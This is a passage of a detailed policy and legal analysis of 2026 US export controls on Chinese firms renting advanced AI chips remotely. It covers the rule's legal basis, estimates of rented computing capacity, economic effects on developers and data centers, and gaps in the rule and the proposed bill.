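A court could also give weight to the ordinary meaning of "transfer", which is passing something to someone else, since judges sometimes use a term's everyday meaning to interpret an unclear definition. Congress also copied BIS's 2016 wording when BIS's public position was that supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR. BIS can answer that the definition clearly covers a change of end use alone, and that the opinions did not interpret that definition. Its reading is plausible, but a court deciding the question afresh could accept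 or reject it.

### Chips inside the United States

BIS's authority over reexports and in-country transfers does not cover remote access to chips in a Virginia data center, because a reexport starts in a foreign country and an in-country transfer takes place within one. The remaining category is export. The statute, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Definitions*, says this includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". That phrase covers any method of sending, but the item must still leave the country. The chips stay in Virginia, and computing power is not itself an item under ECRA.

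BIS could argue that the definition of export covers more than the acts it lists, because it says "includes". But the listed acts all involve an item going abroad or controlled information reaching a foreign person, and a court would probably expect any unlisted act to be similar. BIS has not tried this argument for rented chips. It describes the November rule as dealing with computing power in foreign data centers.

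BIS could regulate some rentals of chips in the United States indirectly, by controlling what the customer downloads. If a developer trains a model in Virginia and downloads its weights in Shanghai, the weights leave the United States. But Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on some model weights.

Reviving the control on model weights would raise the question of who must get the export license. BIS reasoned in 2009 that a foreign customer who downloads its data cannot be the "exporter", because an exporter must be in the United States, and that the cloud provider is not normally the exporter either. The control would also not cover a developer that left its model on the American servers and used it there.

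### Controls on US persons' activities

ECRA gives BIS one power that does not depend on an item moving. Under the U.S. Code, the President "shall control" the activities of US persons, wherever they are, relating to specific:

- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services.

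This power does apply in Virginia. If an American cloud provider knows that a customer is training a model for a foreign military intelligence agency, BIS can require a license even though the chips stay in the United States. It can apply the same rule to an American engineer employed by the Malaysian data center. BIS's second answer in 2009 shows that it has treated cloud services this way from the beginning. Its May 2025 warning about AI training relied partly on the same kind of control.

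The power is narrow in two ways. It covers only US persons, so BIS can reach the Malaysian company's American staff and suppliers but not the company itself. The activity must also relate to something on the list. BIS could argue that any advanced Chinese model might eventually help the Chinese military, but the word "specific" suggests that Congress wanted a closer connection. A developer of shopping assistants would ordinarily fall outside the list.

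### The dispute over past deployments

The November rule's assertions about earlier data centers that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely are contestable, according to Morrison Foerster. If BIS is right that some of these deployments already needed licenses, companies could owe penalties for business they thought was lawful.

Some earlier rentals did need a license, for example when a US person knowingly supported a weapons program. A data center could also have broken the law by ignoring a license condition or acquiring smuggled chips. The dispute matters most for ordinary commercial rentals.

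To show that these were unlawful, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use the headquarters test of November 2023, which covered in-country transfers as well as exports. If renting a thousand H100s made the developer their new end user, the data center in the example needed a license in mid-2024. In the November rule, BIS describes the existing requirement as covering chips transferred "for" Chinese-headquartered companies, which could include chips that someone else operates on their behalf. The government would generally have five years to seek the maximum fine of $5.76 million.

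BIS's other statements suggest the opposite. In the same rule, it calls the restrictions on data centers "new" and an "extension" of existing controls. In October 2023 it asked the public how it might regulate IaaS providers, which would have been odd if large rentals to Chinese companies were about to require licenses. In May 2025 it warned only about AI training for weapons or military intelligence. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, says US export controls did not bar this kind of remote access before the November rule.

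Courts generally do not let an agency punish conduct without fair warning that it was illegal. A data center that followed the department's published opinions would have a good defense against a fine for an ordinary rental, and a better one against prosecution, which requires a willful violation. That defense is weaker for anyone who knew the rental had a military purpose.

Existing customers pose another difficulty for BIS, because an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user. If a data center has rented 5,000 H100s to the same Chinese company since 2025 and continues after the rule takes effect, neither has changed, so it is hard to identify a transfer that needs a license. A new contract or a larger rental might count. This may be why BIS threatens such data centers with restrictions on future exports instead of fines. BIS clearly has power over the next shipment of chips,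 even if it could not lawfully fine the data center for continuing an old service.

### What a court could review

Companies usually challenge federal rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a rule that is arbitrary, poorly explained or contrary to law. ECRA exempts BIS's functions under it from that act's provisions on judicial review and public comment. A cloud company therefore cannot use the act to argue that BIS failed to explain why it departed from its 2009 position.

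Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency has clearly exceeded its powers, but the second kind rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not let BIS put companies on the Entity List over human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS plainly lacked the power. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass" and required challengers to show that the agency had violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Nothing in ECRA specifically prohibits BIS from treating a change of cloud customers as a change of end use, so a direct challenge to the rule would probably fail even if the court thought BIS's reading was weaker than the challenger's.

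The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) does not give challengers a new way to get the November rule into court. In that case, the Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court based its decision on the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, and ECRA exempts BIS from those provisions.

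If the government prosecuted a data center operator for an unlicensed transfer, the judge would have to decide what "in-country transfer" means and could no longer defer to BIS under *Chevron*. A company might also argue against deference if the government sued to collect a fine, although it is less certain how much of BIS's decision the court could re-examine. *Loper Bright* lets judges give weight to an agency's view, especially one the agency has held consistently since Congress passed the law, but BIS's view of cloud computing has not been consistent.

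Courts might still defer to BIS's interpretation of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court preserved limited deference to agencies on regulations that remain unclear after careful study. That could help BIS with the EAR's definition of "end user", but it would help less with "in-country transfer", because the regulation largely repeats the statute. The Court also warned against deferring to a new interpretation that unfairly surprises people who relied on the old one, and operators of earlier data centers would argue that they had relied on the old one.

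A challenger could also argue that BIS is claiming a power of great economic importance without clear permission from Congress, an argument the Supreme Court accepted against an environmental rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The argument is weaker here because the November rule affects only large rentals to companies from certain countries and concerns national security, where courts tend to defer more to the executive branch.

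Courts may not settle the question for years, because a data center that depends on American chips has good reason to apply for a license or drop a customer rather than risk a court case against the agency that approves its supplies.

### What the 2026 bill would settle

The 2026 bill would make much of this argument unnecessary for future rentals. Once the Secretary of Commerce made the required determination, BIS could regulate a foreign person's remote access directly, without having to show that the chip's end use or end user had changed. It could do so whether the chip was in Virginia or Malaysia, and even if the rental began before the restriction.

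BIS would need to make the determination, and probably reissue the November rule, before the rule could rest on the bill's new authority. It would still depend on its older powers for a Chinese developer's Delaware subsidiary, because the bill's definition leaves out such a subsidiary unless foreign employees or the parent company use the chips.

The legality of past rentals would remain in dispute even if the bill passed. Courts presume that a new statute does not make earlier conduct illegal unless Congress clearly says so, and the bill does not address rentals made before its enactment.

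Opponents of the rule could cite the bill to argue that Congress had no reason to add a power BIS already had, and that listing remote access beside in-country transfer shows the two are different. Senator Dave McCormick gave them some support when he introduced the Senate version. According to Latham & Watkins, he described developers training models on advanced chips remotely and said that BIS "has no authority to require a license". Representative John Moolenaar's description of the House bill suits BIS better, since he said it "makes it clear" that export-control law covers cloud computing.

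Passing the bill would not imply that the rule had lacked a legal basis. Courts presume that an amendment has some effect, but the bill would have a substantial effect even if BIS's reading of in-country transfer is correct, because it would also cover data centers in the United States and foreign customers' use of any item under US jurisdiction. The House passed the bill ten months before BIS issued the rule, so its members were not judging the rule. Courts are also generally wary of using the beliefs of Congress in 2026 to decide what an earlier Congress meant in 2018. Congress could remove the remaining doubt by adding a sentence that preserves BIS's existing authority.

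## How much computing power Chinese companies rent and what losing it would cost them

Chinese companies probably get about a third of their AI computing power from chips outside China, much of it rented. Central estimates put this capacity at about one million H100s' worth in 2026. The true figure could be anywhere from just over half that to nearly double, because cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and US law doesn't require them to report it. Losing all of this capacity would slow Chinese developers considerably. The early effects of the November rule are hard to separate from those of other pressures.

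### Documented rentals

| Chinese customer | Location and provider | Chips | Reported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | United States, Oracle | Nvidia, number unknown | June 2024 | Anonymous sources |
| Shenzhen University | Amazon's cloud, through a Chinese reseller | A100 and H100, number unknown | August 2024 | Public tender |
| INF Tech | Jakarta, Indonesia, Indosat | About 2,300 Blackwell | November 2025 | Press investigation |
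| Tencent | Osaka, Japan, Datasection | 15,000 B200 | December 2025 | Provider's disclosures and press investigation |
| ByteDance | Johor, Malaysia, Oracle | Nvidia, number unknown | 2026 | Press and analysts' reports |
| Moonshot | Thailand, provider unnamed | "High-end" Nvidia, number unknown | Summer 2026 | US official's statement |
| Alibaba | Johor, Malaysia, Speedmatrix | Nvidia, number unknown | 2026 | Press report |

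Public tenders are the most reliable evidence, but the purchases in them are small. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tenders in 2024 and found that Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for its Amazon account. Amazon's list price was then about $98 an hour for a server with eight H100s, so that sum would have rented one for less than two weeks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. The count is evidence of widespread interest, but it doesn't measure how much computing power anyone obtained.

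Providers' disclosures cover much larger deals but don't always name the customer. Datasection, a listed Japanese company, announced contracts for Nvidia chips without naming the client, which the Financial Times identified as Tencent. Carnegie puts the deal at $1.2 billion. It covers 15,000 chips with the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, or 45 times the November rule's threshold.

The Wall Street Journal traced INF Tech's chips from an American server maker to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company that paid about $100 million for the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s. The Tencent and INF Tech deals are the only ones in the table with a published chip count, and together they make up about 4% of the estimated million. Outsiders have had to guess the size of the clusters that make up nearly all of the rest.

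The most important of these is ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calls it the biggest variable in its estimate of remote access. ByteDance also uses Nvidia chips through Aolani Cloud, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that ChinaTalk cites. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

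The evidence on Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is weaker. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) attributes the claim about Thailand to Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser. In November the company was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud providers (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*), but that report does not describe a completed rental.

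Bloomberg also obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, or 256 chips at the usual eight per server (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, they concern a different problem, because these servers were inside China, where the United States does not allow B300 sales.

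Rentals inside the United States are legal, as Carnegie points out, but they are the least documented. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting advanced chips there from Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

### Rented chips compared with other sources

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit operations by an H100's.

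| Source of computing power | Central estimate | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |

If the other three estimates are right, the range for remote access implies a share of between 25% and 50%.

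The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because analysts can work out much of Nvidia's and AMD's Chinese sales from company filings. Nearly all of these chips, such as the A800, H800 and H20, did not need a license when China bought them. The figure excludes the H200s that BIS has been willing to license since January 2026, because ChinaTalk could not confirm any of those orders. For Chinese-made chips, ChinaTalk relied mainly on company reports and unit counts from Epoch AI. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total.

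ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling combines a think tank's figure for 2024 with its own simulation for 2025. The simulation gave a median of 240,000 until news broke of a criminal case over an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, which raised the median by 30% to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate, with a median of 660,000 through 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

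To estimate remote access, ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project in Southeast Asia and to Chinese use of American, European and other Asian data centers, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew values at random from these ranges many times, and the median result was 1,026,000. The simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the total, but it cannot correct a bad guess about the multiplier or the Johor cluster.

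The remote-access figure also includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves abroad, which could be substantial. A supply-chain source told Reuters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips during the roughly one year when exporters doubted whether the headquarters test still applied (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). BIS's May 2026 guidance did not require anyone to stop using chips already in operation.

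The H100-equivalent measures only calculating speed. By that measure an H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory arguably makes it the better chip for running finished models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, so rented chips are probably a larger share of its capacity for training models than for running them.

### Other estimates of rented capacity

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead sets upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and the capacity that leading American AI laboratories use. About 9 million remain. China could reach this total only by renting every chip on the rental market.

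The lower bound, 670,000, is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projects that Chinese companies will have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 (range 680,000 to 1.46 million) and 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (range 1.97 million to 3.91 million), according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The 2027 figure happens to match ChinaTalk's total for all sources, but it covers only remote access. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) carried the same central figures three weeks before BIS announced the November rule, so they are projections of what would have happened without it. China would have added about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of remote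 access in 2027, as much as ChinaTalk counted inside China from all sources. The rule could therefore matter more for future growth than for the capacity Chinese companies already use.

The researchers' agreement on around one million is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they draw on many of the same press reports. Nick Corvino's estimate in ChinaTalk's second article is more independent. He estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though he describes this method as less precise. His result supports the total but provides little evidence of how much of it China rents.

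A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000.

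Remote access still makes up about 36% of China's computing power under Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure. Epoch AI's report implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. Adding 660,000 smuggled and ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 abroad gives 2.9 million. A Chinese total of 2.8 million would be 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies have sold worldwide, or 9% without the chips abroad.

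### What BIS has counted

When BIS announced the November rule, it did not say how much computing power China rents, EconoTimes notes. The rule's threshold of 757 H100s is less than 0.1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for remote access.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August BIS was still working out how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. BIS may have learned a good deal from that review, but the rule followed only three months later, and the government has published no figure to compare with the private ones. Without one, it will be hard to judge how much the rule reduces rentals. ChinaTalk argues that only mandatory reporting by cloud providers would settle the question.

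### How useful the chips abroad are for training

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use their capacity abroad for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay as data travels over long distances. The reader who cited the Chinese speech disagreed and thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

Latency limits how far apart the chips in a cluster can be, so a million scattered chips are less useful for training than a million in one place. Engineers can still work far from the cluster, and Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

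Some demand is for running models rather than training them. Moonshot asked about training clusters in Europe, but its inquiries were mainly about capacity for answering users' requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Losing that capacity would make it harder for Moonshot to serve and earn money from customers outside China, but would not stop it from developing models.

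### How much a cutoff would slow Chinese developers

Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

That delay is longer than one would expect from the national figures. If development time rises in proportion to the computing power lost, a company that loses 36% needs 1 ÷ 0.64, or 1.56, times as long, so six months of development would take a little over nine. A company would have to lose half its computing power for its development time to double. Moonshot may well depend on foreign chips that heavily, since it is a start-up and, unlike Alibaba and Huawei, does not make its own. But release dates also depend on research, data and commercial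 timing, and anonymous sources close to a company can have reasons to exaggerate or play down its difficulties.

The forecast also assumes a complete cutoff, which the November rule does not impose. BIS can license large rentals, and small ones do not need a license. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares strict enforcement with a policy of trading concessions with China and considers a middle path more likely than either. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a delay of a few months for Moonshot than a full doubling.

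The effect of the chip rule is hard to isolate in the case of Z.AI, another Chinese developer. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' success in preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it can explain little of the delay that had built up by then. The source said the new restrictions could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

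The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies with delayed flagship models and also attributes the delays to both measures. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is the most pessimistic. Each measure probably makes the other more harmful, because a developer that can no longer distill American models needs more computing power to make the same progress, just as that power becomes harder to rent.

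### What could replace rented chips

Chinese-made chips are the obvious substitute. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that they will make up nearly 90% of the high-end AI chips sold in China this year. A high share is to be expected when the main foreign supplier can sell very little there, so it does not show that Chinese factories can meet the demand.

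Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to tests by DeepSeek researchers cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate, replacing the 1,026,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts abroad would take about 1.7 million 910Cs. China has acquired about 650,000 since early 2024. ChinaTalk rates a 910C at 77% of an H100 based on the chip's advertised speed, so its total for Chinese-made chips may be somewhat too high.

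Huawei also struggles to match the scale of American data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

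Licensed H200s could fill the gap sooner. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, and BIS has reportedly capped licenses at 75,000 chips per customer, according to King. Fourteen customers buying the maximum could replace all the estimated capacity abroad. But China Money Network reports that US conditions have complicated approvals and that the Chinese government has been reluctant to let companies buy. TrendForce said in August that successful shipments remained "highly uncertain".

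**Smuggled chips** are expensive and hard to maintain. The black-market price of a B300 rack has risen to $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them, according to ChinaTalk. This is a bigger problem in a large training cluster, where a few failed chips can interrupt the whole job. Even so, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a model with thousands of chips smuggled into China in pieces. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched.

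American data centers may be the easiest replacement, because the November rule's end-use control does not cover them. Carnegie predicted in May 2026 that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. They can do so on a large scale only if American providers have enough spare capacity and want the business while Congress considers tighter controls.

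**More efficient models** reduce the need for chips. On November 23 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If that is right, Z.AI has partly made up for the delay to its larger model. But developers with more chips can use the same techniques, so efficiency helps Chinese companies progress but doesn't necessarily help them catch up. Poe Zhao, who runs the publication Hello China Tech, told Agence France-Presse that Nvidia chips make the best AI work "faster and easier" but are no longer the only path.

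### Lost revenue and customers

Data-center operators in Southeast Asia have the most to lose because Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). She expects financiers and Chinese AI companies to suffer too. Carnegie reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. Lenders may have counted on income from these contracts, so a cancellation could leave an operator with debt and no tenant.

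The earliest sign of an effect is a fall in rental prices. Renting a B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on November 24, or 7% less, according to an index by Liquid Compute. An operator renting out 1,000 of them all year would earn about $63 million instead of $68 million. The comparison may understate the rule's effect, because demand jumped between those dates during the rush by Chinese companies to reserve chips, which The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described.

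Prices have fallen only 7% so far, but most of the losses are still to come if BIS refuses licenses. Operators that already serve large Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain one. Some are looking for other customers. Liquid Compute's chief executive said Asian data centers were "trying to broker it into the US", meaning that they want to rent their spare capacity to American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). If they succeed, the chips will stay in use and the operators' losses will be modest.

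Malaysia has the most at stake. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that investors and lenders are reassessing the risks. That figure is money companies have committed, not revenue they will lose. Many of the projects have American tenants. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) notes that American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars to the region.

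Operators also have reasons besides the November rule to drop Chinese customers. Before BIS announced the rule, Nvidia had told its cloud partners abroad to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese business, Downing reports. On November 24, Malaysia began advising its data centers not to serve seven US-blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

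Opponents of broad controls also warn that cloud customers will switch to suppliers that do not use American chips. There is little sign of this outside China so far. Chinese buyers had already turned to Huawei and other domestic chip makers before November. In Southeast Asia, the operators losing Chinese tenants still own Nvidia chips and are trying to rent them to American customers, which would tie the operators more closely to US suppliers. That could change when they next buy hardware, since Malaysian and Singaporean companies now need a US license for each new shipment of advanced chips.

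## Which kinds of access the law would and would not reach

The November 2026 rule covers large rentals abroad by companies headquartered in China and a few other places. The 2026 bill would also let BIS regulate small rentals, rentals of chips inside the United States, hosted software, and rentals by customers from any foreign country. The bill's main gap is that it would not cover Chinese companies' American subsidiaries, which ECRA does not count as foreign.

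### Nine cases under three sets of rules

The table shows whether each use needs a license. In the last column, "yes" means BIS could require one if the Secretary of Commerce made the necessary determination and BIS wrote the broadest rule the bill allows. In every case, the data center acquired its chips lawfully, the rental is new, and the customer has an ordinary commercial purpose and is not on the Entity List. The "before" column follows the traditional reading of ECRA, which BIS now partly disputes.

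| Case | Before November 2026 | November 2026 rule | 2026 bill at its broadest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same company rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia | No | No | Yes |
| Its Delaware subsidiary rents 5,000 H100s | No | Yes in Malaysia, no in Virginia | Only if foreign persons use the chips |
| A Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of three unlinked sites abroad | No | No | Yes |
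| A Singaporean reseller rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for a Chinese customer | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese shopping site runs its recommender system on 5,000 H100s in Malaysia | No | No | Yes |
| A user in China queries an American model hosted in the cloud | No | No | Unclear for the chip, probably yes for the software |
| An Emirati company rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia | No | No | Yes |
| A Chinese engineer uses controlled chip-design software online | No | No | Yes |

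The first case is easy. Five thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 79.2 million, more than six times the November rule's threshold.

BIS chose to leave some of the gaps in the November rule and could close them by amending it. For example, it could drop the exception for recommender systems, lower the threshold or extend the rule to Emirati companies. BIS probably could not cover chips in Virginia, or software that runs there, without a new law, because nothing it controls leaves the country.

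### Chips inside the United States

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the new control applies to data centers "wherever located", which seems to include those in Virginia. But the rule requires a license only for an export, reexport or in-country transfer. Bringing chips into the United States is none of these, since a reexport goes from one foreign country to another.

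The rule could also affect chips bound for US data centers if they are shipped between other countries first. Suppose a manufacturer ships H100s from Taiwan to Mexico, where a factory builds them into servers for a Virginia data center. The shipment to Mexico is a reexport. If the manufacturer knows that the data center will rent the chips to a Chinese company, the phrase "wherever located" could be read to require a license for that shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security probably did not intend this, because the preamble repeatedly refers to foreign and overseas data centers, and the bureau's press release described the target as data centers "in third countries".

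Chips in the United States could also count toward the threshold when an operator links its sites. If a provider gives a Chinese customer access to 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Virginia and runs them as one system, the total is about 15.8 million TPP. The preamble could be read to include both groups in the count, in which case access to the Malaysian chips would need a license but access to the Virginia chips would not.

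A Chinese group can also own chips in the United States. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) applies the headquarters test for chip sales to "all destinations outside the United States". A Chinese developer's Delaware subsidiary can therefore buy 5,000 H100s for a building in Virginia without an export license, and engineers in Shanghai can then log in to them.

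The bill would let BIS restrict remote access to controlled chips when the user is a foreign person in a different location from the chip. It would apply to chips in the United States no matter who owns them or where they were made.

### Who counts as a foreign person

The bill uses ECRA's existing definition of a foreign person, which depends on immigration status for individuals and on legal organization for companies. Neither tells BIS who ultimately controls the user. Applied to some likely users, the definition in the U.S. Code gives these results:

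| User | Foreign person? |
|---|---|
| A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company | No |
| A Singapore subsidiary of an American company | Yes |
| A Chinese citizen with a US green card, working in Shanghai | No |
| A Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa in California | Yes |
| An American citizen employed by a laboratory in Shanghai | No, but the laboratory is |

The engineer in California is also a "United States person", because ECRA uses that term for anyone in the United States. BIS could therefore control the engineer's remote access under the bill and can already control the engineer's work on certain weapons.

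Suppose the Delaware subsidiary employs only American citizens and green-card holders in California. They rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia, train a model and send the weights to the parent company in Shanghai. No foreign person uses the chips, so the rental falls outside the bill's definition of remote access.

Sending the weights abroad is a separate step that BIS could control as an export. The AI Diffusion Rule did this for some advanced models, and Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, described a warning sign that BIS added for a nearly identical case, in which a cloud provider in the United States trains an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and transfers the weights to it. But the November rule removed the control on weights, so most such transfers currently need no license.

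The gap is smaller if the parent's own staff use the subsidiary's servers. An engineer in Shanghai who logs in is a foreign person, and so is the parent company that employs the engineer. The bill would let BIS require a license both for gaining that access and for providing it, so the subsidiary could also need a license to let the engineer in.

BIS could argue that the parent has access whenever it directs the subsidiary's work, even if no one in Shanghai logs in. That argument is weaker under the bill than under the November rule, which covers "direct or indirect access", because the bill's definition does not include the word "indirect". Congress could fix this by adding the headquarters test to the bill.

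A Chinese company might not need a subsidiary. ECRA's definition leaves out companies "organized to do business in the United States" as well as those incorporated there. Foreign companies can register branches with American states, so a Chinese developer with a registered branch in California might claim to fit that description. A court could well reject the claim, because "organized" usually refers to how a company comes into existence. But the developer could argue that Congress meant something different here, since it used the clearer phrase "organized under the laws of the United States" when it defined a US person a few paragraphs later.

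Under the headquarters test, a start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no parent company in a covered country falls outside section 744.24, even if its founders and investors remain in China. The bill would cover the start-up because a company organized only in Singapore is a foreign person.

### Resellers and split rentals

McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The November rule covers this kind of resale if it is large enough.

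The threshold applies to the computing power that reaches covered companies. If the Singaporean reseller rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia and passes 700 to a Chinese customer and the rest to Japanese ones, the covered share is about 11.1 million TPP. That is below the threshold, provided the data center has no other covered customers, whose computing power would also count.

Under the bill, BIS could require a license for the reseller's access, the Chinese customer's access or both, since each is a foreign person. If the reseller were an American company, its own access would fall outside the definition, but BIS could still require a license for giving the customer in Shanghai access to the chips.

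A customer with 500 H100s at each of three unlinked sites uses 23.7 million TPP in total, nearly twice the threshold, but the November rule counts each site separately. The bill is about what a foreign person uses, so BIS could more naturally set a limit on each customer's total rentals everywhere. BIS would still need to learn about those rentals from companies that do not share their customer lists.

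BIS could partly close this gap without the bill by attaching conditions to chip shipments. It already does this for H200-class chips going to China. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires license applicants to list remote users in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and remote users whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of them.

New shipments to Malaysia now need a license too, so BIS could ask for the same list there and look for customers that appear on several lists. The list would cover every remote user from those places, so it would also show rentals far below 757 chips. However, companies headquartered in the US do not need the Malaysian destination license, and they would have to report on their customers only if BIS made that a condition of their exemption.

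### Customers and uses that the rule exempts

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is not in Country Group D:5, so an Emirati company can rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia without triggering section 744.24. But the UAE is in D:4, a group of countries that raise missile-proliferation concerns. Morrison Foerster explain that the November rule restored the earlier license requirements for shipping advanced chips to that group. An Abu Dhabi company therefore needs a license to have the chips delivered to the UAE, but it can use the ones in Malaysia remotely without a license.

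The same difference between buying and renting led BIS to write the rule for China. There may be a good reason to treat the UAE differently. BIS licenses shipments there partly because of what might happen to the chips afterward, and chips that stay in a Malaysian data center cannot be resold from Abu Dhabi. But if the worry is that an Emirati company would train a model for someone else, keeping the chips in Malaysia does little to prevent that.

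The bill would let BIS cover the Emirati company by name, by country or as part of a general rule. BIS could also choose not to regulate the company and regulate only customers that pass computing power to China. In that case, the November rule would also cover a Chinese customer that gets computing power through the Emirati company, because it includes indirect access.

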